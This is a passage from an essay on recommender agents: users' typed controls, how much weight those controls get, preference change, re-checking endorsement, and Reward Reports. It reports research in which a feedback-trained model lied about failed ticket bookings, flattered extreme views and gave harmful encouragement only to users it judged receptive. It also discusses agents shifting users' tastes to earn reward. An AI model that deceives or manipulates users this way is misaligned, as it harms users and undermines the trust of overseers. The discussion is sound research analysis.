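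Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) measured the gap on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In early 2023 they compared the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for 806 users with the latest posts from accounts those users followed. The political posts chosen by the ranking were more likely than the latest political posts to express anger (62% compared with 52%) and to be hostile to the other political side (46% compared with 38%). Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose.

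Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility but may have reinforced echo chambers, so replacing behavioural data with stated preferences would remove one distortion but might add another.

### Adding the user's words to the score

CTRL-Rec starts with the usual weighted sum of predicted responses and adds one term for what the user has asked for:

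score(u, i, r) = base score(u, i) + w_control × v(u, i, r)

Here r is a request that user u has typed, such as "never recommend me war movies". The function v estimates how satisfied the user would be with item i given that request, and w_control is the weight on this estimate. The base score contains the behavioural data.

A language model could estimate v for one film easily, but a large platform may have billions of items and would need a separate judgement for each. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by training a much cheaper model to imitate the language model's judgements:

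1. A language model writes a wide range of requests that users might make, including one-off wishes, lasting rules and aspirations. It bases them on real users of MovieLens, a film-rating site.
2. A second language model scores how well randomly chosen films match each request. This produces 220,000 examples.
3. The researchers train two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. One handles the user and the request, and the other handles the film. Training adjusts them until multiplying the two lists together, number by number, and adding up the results gives roughly the language model's score.
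4. The system calculates every film's list in advance. When a user types a request, it has to calculate only one new list and multiply it with the stored ones.

Suppose the request is embedded as (0.9, 0.2) and two films as (0.8, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.6). The first film scores 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82 and the second scores 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21, so the first fits the request much better. Real embeddings are far longer, but the calculation is the same and takes very little time.

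This speed lets the request affect which items the system considers. A large feed retrieves a small pool of candidates and then ranks them. Many research systems that use language models only reorder the pool. If the evening agent's pool contains no documentaries because the user rarely opens them, reordering it can't produce one, however clearly the user asks.

### The weight on the user's words

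The user's request may still have no effect if w_control is too low. Suppose Item A has a base score of 0.8 but fits the request poorly, at 0.1, while Item B has a base score of 0.4 and fits it well, at 0.9.

| w_control | Score of A | Score of B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.58 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.30 | B |

B wins when 0.4 + 0.9w is greater than 0.8 + 0.1w, so w must be above 0.5. When w is 0.2, the user can't get B to the top by rewording the request, even if the agent visibly understands it. A would win by 0.8 to 0.6 even if A didn't fit the request at all and B fitted it perfectly.

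Whoever sets w_control therefore decides whether the user's stated aims count. If an operator tunes it like its other weights, in live tests that measure time spent, it will probably lower w_control whenever users ask for things that reduce their viewing time. Carroll and colleagues note that a platform could easily let users set this weight themselves.

The operator could also combine the two scores differently. If it first removed everything with a fit below 0.5 and then ranked the rest by behaviour, B would come first whatever the weight. Multiplying the scores would also put B first, by 0.36 to 0.08. A cut-off suits firm instructions such as "no gambling", since high predicted engagement can't override it. But it relies on an accurate estimate of fit, and a film wrongly scored at 0.4 would be removed. For a vaguer wish, such as "more thoughtful things", a weight is safer because a mistake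 only moves an item down.

### A test with film enthusiasts

Carroll and colleagues tested CTRL-Rec with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for their ideal recommendations using both typed requests and filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes using only the filters. After each round, participants rated their experience on scales from 1 to 7.

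| | Requests and filters | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Effort | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% |
| Films the person had already seen | 5% | 15% |

Four of the six differences were statistically significant, but those in effort and in films marked "Interested" were not. Participants used the box in ways that filters can't handle. One asked for films to enjoy with a partner. Another wrote a very detailed request, then decided to leave the next one vague so as not to "just be given exactly what I want".

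The researchers ranked films by behaviour and by fit with the user's request, then combined each film's places in the two rankings, with a weight (w_control) of 0.995 on fit. Combining the raw scores had worked less well. They describe the method as an interpolation. If that means the remaining 0.005 went to behaviour, a film needed a lead of 199 places in the behavioural ranking to make up for trailing by one place in the other. In that case, participants used a recommender that nearly always followed their requests, and the results are weak evidence about a feed in which the request is one signal among many.

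The result on likes is encouraging for operators, who might fear that doing what users ask would make them less interested. But 19 people are too few to rule out a modest fall in likes, and they were film enthusiasts, some of whom the researchers knew personally. They also didn't have to watch anything, and pressing "Interested" on a three-hour drama during a study is much easier than choosing it over comedy clips at ten at night. The study therefore provides little evidence about the conflict between impulse and considered wants that makes the weight important.

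### What the platforms offer

Large platforms added several controls of this kind in 2026. In a June post reproduced in civictech.guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, conceded that a feed learns from what people tap and watch but "you don't really get to tell it what you want". Instagram's Your Algorithm feature shows users the topics the system has inferred and lets them add or remove some. Mosseri called topics "only the start" and said the company was working on letting users request people, moods and types of content.

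In October, Facebook went further by letting users type what they want to see more or less of. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes this feature and reports that when users mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Meta's promise that recommendations will adapt within the same session.

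Threads, Meta's text-based network, has a more temporary control. Users write a public post beginning with "Dear Algo" and describe what they want to see more or less of, and the feed adjusts for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Anyone can repost the request to apply it to their own feed. This is a pleasant way to share an interest in podcasts, but a poor way to ask for less content about gambling or eating disorders, because the user has to disclose the problem publicly.

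| Control | What the user changes | What later behaviour can do |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's Your Algorithm | Topics, from a list or in plain words | Meta weighs it together with the request |
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | Topics, from a list | It can't undo an edit to the list, but it still affects the ranking |
| Threads' Dear Algo | Topics, for three days | It can make the change last longer |
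| TikTok's Manage Topics | How often some topics appear | The control never removes a topic completely, so there is always some behaviour to learn from |
| Bonsai, a research feed | Ranking weights, and the description of what is relevant | The weights stay as the user set them |

Only Bonsai lets the user set ranking weights. None of these controls changes the objective, because the operator still decides what the prediction models learn to predict and which measures a new version must improve. On the platforms, users also can't see the equivalent of w_control. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta did not disclose how it weights Dear Algo requests against other signals or what happens when two requests conflict.

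### When a click contradicts an instruction

Suppose the evening agent's user removes true crime on Sunday morning, then watches a true-crime film to the end on Wednesday night. They might have changed their mind, or this might be the habit they were trying to break.

Trattner argues that an explicit removal or pause should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. A softer request to "show less" can adapt to the user's behaviour, as long as the operator makes this clear. According to Trattner, Meta combines people's written instructions on Facebook with its existing signals, which leaves users unsure when an instruction might stop having an effect.

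Guo and colleagues at Meta describe a more definite rule for the list of interests. Their system stores users' additions and removals separately from its own inferences, and these edits take precedence until the user changes them. If the evening agent worked this way, it could not put true crime back on the list because of Wednesday's film.

However, the list is only one influence on the feed. Meta's ordinary ranking models still learn from what people watch, and they can recommend a true-crime film without using the list. A filter then has to identify the film as true crime and remove it. A user can therefore fully control the list but have much less control over what appears on the screen.

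Additions fade differently. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a new interest gets extra weight only for a limited period. Guo and colleagues explain that a new topic needs such temporary help because it has no history of clicks and would otherwise lose to familiar ones. The user's reactions then become ordinary behavioural data. The system also looks for more videos on the topic if the user has seen little of it lately, so whether the topic keeps appearing does not depend only on clicks.

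Threads relies on behaviour more openly. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that engaging with lots of the requested posts should lead the main algorithm to keep showing them. This suits someone who is following a basketball series, but it works less well for the evening agent's user, who asked for documentaries because they don't choose them when tired. Skipping documentaries for three days would end the experiment and confirm the old ranking.

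A reasonable rule for the evening agent would be to use behavioural data to choose among the items that the user's instructions allow, but never to lift a restriction. If the user keeps watching what they removed, the agent could ask about it the next morning. The user might then restore true crime, or ask for a stronger block.

### Buttons that did little

The Cunningham workshop found that few people use the controls that platforms provide. One reason may be that the controls have weak effects. *Does This Button Work?* (2022), by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation, is the largest independent test of such controls. They had 22,722 volunteers install a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals or, for a control group, no signal. The researchers estimated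 how often YouTube later recommended similar videos.

"Don't recommend channel" worked best, preventing 43% of the unwanted recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. The test predates the newer controls, and YouTube may have treated "Not interested" as feedback on one video rather than a whole subject, though many users would surely have meant the subject.

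### Whether a recommender follows a written profile

Users can say what they mean in plain language, but the system still has to apply it to each item. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recommenders that work from a written profile of the user. A language model wrote each profile from 50 films in a person's history. The researchers then added a sentence asking for more or less of something, and compared the rankings of 100 films, half of which matched the request, before and after the addition.

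The requests covered 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies", with ten users for each. Zhou and colleagues scored each ranking by the share of pairs of one matching and one non-matching film in which the matching film ranked higher. The score runs from 0, when all the matching films come last, to 1, when they all come first. With 50 films of each kind, there are 2,500 pairs.

The default recommender, in which a language model scored every film, moved 89 of the 94 topics up when asked for more and 76 down when asked for less, but the average shift was small. Requests for more raised the score by 0.048, or about 119 of the 2,500 pairs, and requests for less lowered it by 0.027, or about 67 pairs. A request to avoid films in which the dog dies changed about three pairs, too few for a user to notice.

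Much of this weakness arose because the language model was given only each film's title and a short description, which rarely mentions the dog. When Zhou and colleagues added a note to each film on whether it matched the topic, requests to see less of a topic became about six times as effective. An operator that offers to filter out a subject therefore needs good information about its catalogue as well as a model that can interpret the request.

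A faster recommender, which compared embeddings of the profile and the film, raised films on a topic by 0.047 when the profile said that the user did not want that topic. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a subject, even a negative one, makes the profile's embedding more similar to films about it. CTRL-Rec also uses embeddings, but trains them on judgements about requests, some of which ask to exclude things. This should help, but an operator ought to check by testing requests like "no war films" separately from requests like "more comedies".

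SteerEval used small, general-purpose models with no training for recommendation, so newer systems can probably do better. It also had to drop 53 content warnings because the language model often misread them or refused to write about them. It tested only the ranking immediately after an edit, and did not measure whether an instruction still works a month later.

### What an edit changes at Meta

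Guo and colleagues report that, on average, Instagram users who declared new interests received a matching video for 79.6% of them later the same day. Some of these videos would have appeared anyway, so Meta switched off parts of the system for randomly chosen groups of users and measured how many matches those users lost.

| Part of the system that Meta removed | Loss in same-day matches |
|---|---|
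| Raised scores for new interests | 8.7 percentage points |
| Top positions reserved for new interests | 11.1 points |
| Searches for videos on declared interests | 13.7 points |
| All of them | 33.5 points |

Meta removed the parts one at a time in this order, and a different order might have divided the total differently. Searching for suitable videos contributed most, which supports Carroll and colleagues' case for letting requests affect retrieval. Since 33.5 points is less than half of 79.6%, more than half of the matches would probably have occurred without any of these parts, although the two figures use slightly different definitions.

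Requests to see less of a topic are harder to assess. In a separate randomised experiment, Meta applied its usual filter and also demoted videos similar to a topic the user had removed. The topic reappeared 11.8% less often on the same day than with the filter alone. Guo and colleagues don't give the share of unwanted videos that still gets through, which matters more to a user who has removed gambling than any figure in the table.

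People also reacted in conflicting ways to the videos they had asked for. They liked 11.55% of them, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. They pressed the button for more of something 6.44 times for each time they pressed the one for less, compared with 2.95 times for other videos. But they skipped slightly more of the requested videos within three seconds and spent 10% less time on each.

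People may ask for things they approve of but don't always feel like watching, or the system may have had to settle for weaker videos to fill an unusual request. These comparisons don't come from an experiment, so they can't distinguish the two explanations. But on this evidence, an operator that tuned w_control to maximize likes would raise it, while one that tuned it to maximize viewing time would lower it, even though users had asked for the same things.

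Trattner proposes testing corrections over time by checking whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. The baseline matters because many interests fade on their own. If true crime falls by half in the month after the evening agent's users ask for less of it, but also falls by a third among similar users who didn't ask, the request accounts for only part of the change. An operator could measure the effect of the request more accurately by following it at full strength for some users and more weakly for others, if they had agreed to take part.

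### Legal rights to choose a feed

Two articles of the European Union's Digital Services Act, both in force, give users some rights over recommender systems. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. Platforms that offer several ways of ordering content must also let users reach the choice directly and change it at any time. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer a version without profiling. Trattner notes that neither article creates a general right to reset a feed.

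A right to choose a feed is of little use if the app doesn't keep the user's choice. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court in Amsterdam over this and won in October 2025. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but these were hard to find, and the profiled feed returned whenever users closed the app or moved to another section. The court ordered Meta to give users in the Netherlands a direct and lasting choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. The decision came from summary proceedings, which provide only provisional relief, and Meta said it would appeal. Meta's *User Control* page, updated in March 2026, lists a feed of the latest posts from followed accounts as an option.

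European guidelines from 2025 on protecting children go further and recommend that feedback from young users have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the European Commission uses them when judging compliance with the Act. The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act that may cover unfair personalization.

These rights mostly let people turn profiling off, which would solve the evening agent's problem with true crime but would also discard everything it has learned about which documentaries the user enjoys. No article sets a minimum weight for a user's instructions. Article 27 does require platforms to give the reasons for the relative importance of their main parameters, and a regulator could reasonably ask Meta to include the weight it gives typed requests.

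## Re-checking endorsement as the agent and the user change

Suppose the operator gives the user's instructions as much weight as the user asked for, and the evening agent follows them for a year. By then the user may want different things, partly because of what the agent has shown them. An agent rewarded for its user's approval can earn more reward by serving the user's tastes better or by shifting those tastes towards things that are easier to supply, and training doesn't distinguish between the two.

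An endorsement the user gave in January therefore needs checking again later. If the user gives a different answer in December, the operator also has to decide which answer counts.

### A model in which the user can change

The usual model of reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* extends it with a variable θ (theta) for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they judge things, such as tastes, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same evening can earn different rewards depending on the state the person is in when they judge it. The agent's action can change θ as well as the outside situation:

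(sₜ, θₜ), action aₜ → (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

The paper calls this a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. In one of its examples, Bob never wants to see conspiracy videos, but if the agent shows him one, he starts to want them. Before the change he gives each video a reward of −100, and afterwards he gives it 100. No policy is best under both sets of rewards, so somebody has to make a moral choice about which judgement counts, and the mathematics can only show what follows from each choice.

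### Judging by the current, final or initial self

One option is to judge each outcome by what the person wants at the time. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning mostly do this, since a click records what the user wants at that moment. With Bob, the first video gives a reward of -100 and each later one gives +100, so converting him yields a net gain from the third video on. The paper also proves a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible selves and can't change back. If the changed self would give a higher average reward than the original ever could, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always change the person.

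Making the agent plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. A misleading headline gets the next click but later reduces the user's trust, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

Another option is to let the user, as they are at the end, judge the whole period. This seems sensible if people grow wiser with time, but it ignores every earlier judgement, so the agent is free to turn the user into whoever is easiest to please. Under this rule, converting Bob is worthwhile even if the agent has only one step to act. The paper compares the rule to the standard training of language assistants, in which people judge answers after reading them.

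Fixing the reward function on the first day looks safer, because the agent gains nothing directly from changing the user's later judgements. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist on that day, the agent will keep him that way, even if he starts to lose interest on his own. Asking him again every month may not help, since he may just repeat that he likes the videos.

An agent that serves the initial self can also change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that serves the original Derek pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he is miserable.

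### Two feeds and two selves

The same conflict can arise in an ordinary feed. Suppose the evening agent could offer a balanced feed, which leaves the user's tastes as they are, or a narrowing feed, which shows more and more true crime and changes their tastes after a month. The table shows how today's user and the later user produced by the narrowing feed would rate each option out of 10.

| | Today's user | Later user |
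|---|---|---|
| Balanced feed | 7 | 7 |
| Narrowing feed | 4 | 9 |
| No agent | 5 | 5 |

Today's user rates the balanced feed 7 and the narrowing feed 4. The user's final self would rate the balanced feed 7 and the narrowing feed 9. If the user rates the feed each month as they are then, the balanced feed gets 7 every month, while the narrowing feed gets 4 in the first month and 9 in each month after that. The narrowing feed's total is behind by 13 to 14 after two months but ahead by 22 to 21 after three, so an agent that plans three months ahead will narrow the feed.

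The operator could instead require both selves to rate the feed at least as highly as having no agent. The balanced feed passes, but the narrowing feed fails because today's user gives it 4, which is lower than their rating for having no agent. The paper proposes a rule of this kind, called ParetoUD. Every self that the agent could bring about must rate the agent's policy at least as highly as a policy of doing nothing. The rule also rejects any passing policy that could be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

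The paper compares eight rules in all, and the other four have problems too:

| Rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Judge by the tastes the person would have had without the agent | The agent can't help them improve on those tastes, and may still influence them badly |
| Maximize current approval, but forbid any effect on how tastes develop | The agent may be unable to do much at all |
| Look only one step ahead | The agent may choose clickbait, and it is less capable |
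| Choose one self as the correct judge | Somebody has to decide which self is correct |

### The cost of requiring both selves to approve

Suppose the user has never enjoyed opera. They would rate a month of it 4 today, but by the end they would love it and rate it 9. These are the same ratings as for the narrowing feed, so no rule that uses only these ratings can distinguish the opera lover from the true-crime addict, and a rule that requires both selves to approve blocks opera as well. More generally, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* acknowledges that doing nothing is often the only policy that ParetoUD allows. It also shows that the same influence can seem welcome when a different story accompanies the same numbers.

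Asking today's user about the change itself can help. They might rate a month of opera 4 but rate a plan for learning to love opera 8. The formal model cannot directly represent this kind of preference, which the paper lists as a limitation. An operator could still offer such plans, with an end date and a way to stop early. A user who signs up for six weeks of opera, knowing that the first two may be dull, has authorised the change, unlike the user of the narrowing feed.

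Requiring permission would still prevent some good changes, because people often come to love things they would never have signed up for. That loss seems acceptable for a feed, since people have many other ways to discover opera. It would be harder to accept for a tutor, whose job is to change what the pupil knows and perhaps what they enjoy.

### Reflective endorsement from the end of the trajectory

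In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will influence what people want and try to set limits on how they do so. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. Their model tracks the outside world, the person's preferences and beliefs, the agent's actions, and the design of the interaction, such as whether autoplay is on. A trajectory τ (tau) records all of these up to a final time T.

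They define reflective endorsement from the standpoint of the person's preferences at the end, θ_T:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

D_refl measures the person's dissatisfaction when they look back on the trajectory. It is high if they would now prefer a different course that was readily available. The operator may use only policies that keep D_refl within the tolerance ε_refl.

Both feeds in the example would pass. The user of the narrowing feed ends up rating it 9 and the balanced feed 7, so they have no regrets. The user of the balanced feed keeps their original tastes and rates it 7 and the narrowing feed 4, so they have no regrets either. Under this definition, the user's final self can only veto a policy. This is less dangerous than having the agent maximize the final self's approval, but an agent can still avoid the veto by changing the user.

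This is why the other constraints matter. Kanwal and Tran add four:

- Inner coherence: the agent should not set the person's layers of preference against each other, for example by feeding a nightly craving that conflicts with being a patient parent in the morning.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would have been under a baseline policy.
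- Epistemic integrity: the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences should not become less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: when the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Bounded influence is the constraint most likely to catch the narrowing feed. Suppose the user's interest in true crime, rated out of 10, would be 4, 5 and 6 over three months with the agent, but 3, 3 and 4 under the baseline. The gaps are 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 5. If the operator had set a limit of 4 on the total, the operator could not use this agent.

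Kanwal and Tran intend a second limit to control how fast preferences shift, but the formula only caps the size of the gap at each moment, so it allows a sudden jump that ends below the cap. The total also keeps growing as long as any gap remains, so even a small, welcome and lasting change eventually uses up the budget.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention may be a suitable baseline in some settings, while an educational agent might be compared with a human tutor. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. They also leave open how to measure regret and how much to tolerate, and they report no experiments, so for now their constraints are best used as a checklist.

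### What thumbs ratings reward

There is more evidence about the simplest kind of approval, a rating given during or just after a conversation. OpenAI used such ratings to help train the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. According to OpenAI, users in small-scale tests seemed to like the update, although some expert testers felt it was slightly off. The update combined several changes, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

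Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated this effect in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which also rated its answers. They then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

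The model learned harmful ways to please people in all four settings. When a booking tool failed, it told users their tickets were booked, since they couldn't see the error. In political conversations, it agreed with users' views, even extreme ones. It learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and to leave out the drawbacks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful.

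For personalized agents, the most worrying result comes from the therapy setting, where the researchers made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their background and give harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At that rate, an operator with a million users would harm 20,000 of them and still have an excellent average satisfaction score.

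The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up to 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about tickets, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

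No real people took part, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. The model is also small and old by current standards, although larger models of the same period (up to 27 billion parameters) became more harmful after the same training. The experiments show that this kind of reward can teach targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does so.

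### How people rate disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models classify and summarise the conversations. They looked for three risks: that the assistant would distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements with its own, or take over actions that ought to express the user's values. In a validation test, the classifier's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, on a four-level scale.

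In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, which occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe risks, compared with under 1% of those about software. In one typical pattern, the assistant wrote complete romantic messages and users appeared to send them unchanged.

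The researchers analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The ratings differed when there were signs that the harm had happened. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their own values, or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, scored well below average. In these conversations, users often expressed regret, such as saying "it wasn't me" about a message that Claude had drafted. But conversations in which users had come to believe something false still scored above average, and most of those users showed no regret.

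This matters for any plan to ask users again later. Waiting can help someone notice that a message didn't sound like them, but it may not help someone who now believes that their neighbours are spying on them, because that belief also affects how they look back on the conversation. Later approval therefore needs to be checked against something other than the user's opinion.

The users who leave ratings may be unusual, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The researchers couldn't see how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People may have liked these conversations for other reasons, such as the warmth of the replies.

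Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Models of this kind supply rewards in training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select answers from increasingly large sets. The share of selected answers that were disempowering changed little as the sets grew. The preference model was therefore less biased towards such answers than the raw thumbs ratings suggest, but it did not reliably select against them.

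### Asking again

The evening agent's operator could reduce these problems by asking its questions at different times. A rating at eleven at night shows how the last film felt. A rating at breakfast reflects the lost sleep, and one a month later can cover the whole pattern. If the user rates their evenings 8 at night and 5 the next morning, the operator should ask which rating the agent ought to serve.

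The operator also needs to know whether the user's standards have changed. Every three months, it could ask the user to rank again the 12 evenings they ranked before the agent started work, without showing them the old order. If the user reverses 20 of the 66 pairs, the coefficient between the old and new rankings is (46 − 20)/66 = 0.39. If the same user's rankings on consecutive days usually have a coefficient of about 0.8, their standards have probably changed.

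The operator could then show the user both rankings and ask what changed. Starting a job with early shifts is a good reason to update the weights. If the user can't explain why they now prefer the evenings with the most true crime, the operator should look more closely at what the agent has been showing them.

Users could answer these questions in bad faith or get bored with them, so the operator should ask rarely and keep the questions short. The operator should also keep the answers to the later questions out of the training reward, because an agent that earned reward for them would have a reason to influence them too.

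### Comparison with people the agent has not influenced

Even an honest explanation may be wrong, because people don't know what they would have liked if they had never used the agent. To help check, the operator could spend three months giving a control group of consenting users a feed that doesn't adapt to them. Suppose 30% of the agent's users become more interested in true crime, compared with 22% of the control group. The agent probably accounts for the difference of 8 percentage points, and something else, such as a popular new series, may account for the rest. This comparison can show whether the agent tends to push people in one direction, but not which users it changed.

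An operator can also look for such effects before it launches an agent. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a model of users, built from their past behaviour, that predicts how a new recommender would change their preferences. The designers define a "trust region" of behaviour they believe is safe and train the recommender to stay within it. Recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour, such as making users more predictable, and still generated engagement. Because the predictions depend on past data, they may miss the effects of an agent that does something new.

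### Cooling off and withdrawing

A cooling-off period gives the user time to reconsider a change before it takes effect. For the evening agent, it makes sense to apply this only to changes that weaken a protection. If the user asks at midnight to remove the penalty for lateness, the agent could wait until the next afternoon and then ask for confirmation. If they ask for a stricter penalty, the agent should apply it at once. The user should choose the length of the delay and be able to skip it for a special occasion, because otherwise the operator would lock in the initial self, as Derek's agent did.

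A longer break from the agent could make the user's next endorsement more independent. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study from before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. This suggests that removing a feed can change people's views and mood, though it doesn't show that they made better judgements about Facebook. A user could spend a week each year with an unpersonalized feed and then decide whether they want the agent back.

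Withdrawing endorsement should take one step, take effect the same evening and leave everything else intact, such as the user's saved films. An operator can restore the old reward weights immediately, but if it has since trained the agent on the user's behaviour, it may also need to restore an earlier version of the model. It can't restore the user's earlier tastes, which is a good reason to check endorsement often in the first few months, when the agent has had less time to change them.

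### Measuring whether people feel understood

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon et al., 2026) introduces a validated questionnaire for asking people whether an AI system seems aligned with their values, which researchers lacked until recently. The team collected 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires and narrowed them to 106 with the help of experts. They then had 607 people rate these statements after seeing one of several AI systems at work, and confirmed the structure of the final scale with a separate sample of 259.

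The scale has 13 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. Eight measure "value understanding", such as whether the system knows why the person prefers a certain action. Five measure "value manifestation", or whether the system's behaviour reflects what the person wants. These five use negative wording, such as "led me away from what I wanted", so the researchers reverse their scores. The overall score is the average of the two parts. There is also a six-statement version, which would be short enough for the evening agent to use every few months.

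The scores for the two parts can differ widely. If a user gives the evening agent 4.5 for understanding and 2 for manifestation, the overall score is 3.25, the same as for an agent that scores 3.25 on both. But the two agents have different problems. The first user feels understood by an agent that does the wrong things, which is how a user might experience a charming but self-serving assistant.

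Each part of the scale is internally consistent, with a reliability of about 0.9 out of 1. To test whether the scale detects real differences, Hegemann and colleagues showed 658 people either a self-driving car that was careful or risky, or a travel assistant that planned a trip to the right London or to London, Ontario. The better systems scored higher on manifestation, by 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the travel assistant. The differences in understanding were smaller, at 0.24 and 0.45.

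A trip to the wrong London is an obvious mistake, but the scale has not been tested on a system that hides its mistakes or changes what people want. The converted Bob would probably rate his agent very highly. Participants also judged short videos and texts rather than agents they had used over time, and all of them came from the United States or Britain. There are no norms yet, so a score of 4 doesn't count as a pass. It can only be compared with another system's score or an earlier score for the same system.

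A fall in the evening agent's score would be a good reason to investigate, but a rise is harder to interpret because the agent may have improved or the user may have adapted to it. Hegemann and colleagues suggest testing the scale as a training signal, but warn that a system trained to raise its score might learn only to appear understanding. They recommend pairing the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression.

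### Keeping a record

These checks will be of little use in a year if nobody remembers what the user approved or why the weights changed. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document for recording this. A Reward Report describes what a system is optimizing for, and its writers update it as they learn how the system behaves in use, whereas earlier AI documentation mostly describes a model or dataset at one moment.

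The report has six sections. For the evening agent, they might include the following:

| Section | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the agent, and the dates when this reward function applies |
| Optimization intent | Rewards absorbing evenings that end on time; known failure: cheerful clips just before a rating |
| Institutional interface | Affects users and their partners; how each can complain |
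| Implementation | Weights, how the agent measures bedtime, and how often it retrains |
| Evaluation | Results of the acceptance test and the search for high-scoring behaviour |
| System maintenance | Review every three months, events that trigger an earlier review, and a changelog |

The optimization section also lists "oversight metrics", which the operator monitors but leaves out of the reward, along with the question of why they are left out. The user's rating a month later belongs among these metrics.

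A Reward Report differs from other documentation mainly in its changelog. Each entry gives the date of a change, the reason for it and what people learned from the previous version. An entry for the evening agent might read: "3 April. Weight on watching cut from 0.02 to 0.005 after the user ranked a two-hour evening below a one-hour one. User approved on 4 April after seeing six sample evenings." The original format doesn't require the sentence about the user's approval, but an operator that claims its users endorse the objective should add it, because otherwise the record would show only what the engineers decided.

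Gilbert and colleagues worked through an example with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback. The exercise raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public use. Gilbert and colleagues didn't test whether answering such questions changes what companies do, and an operator could fill in every section and still ignore the results.

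The events that trigger an early review may be the best protection against that. A review could start when a measurement crosses a set threshold, such as a gap of more than 5 percentage points between the agent's users and the control group. Gilbert and colleagues also suggest giving a defined group of stakeholders the power to demand an audit. For the evening agent, that group should include users' partners, who can often see a change in someone's habits before that person does.

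## Settling conflicts between users and with others affected

When a user's partner demands an audit of the evening agent, the auditor may find nothing wrong with the user's endorsement. The user may understand the objective, reapprove it every three months, and still want films to run until midnight even though they keep the partner awake.

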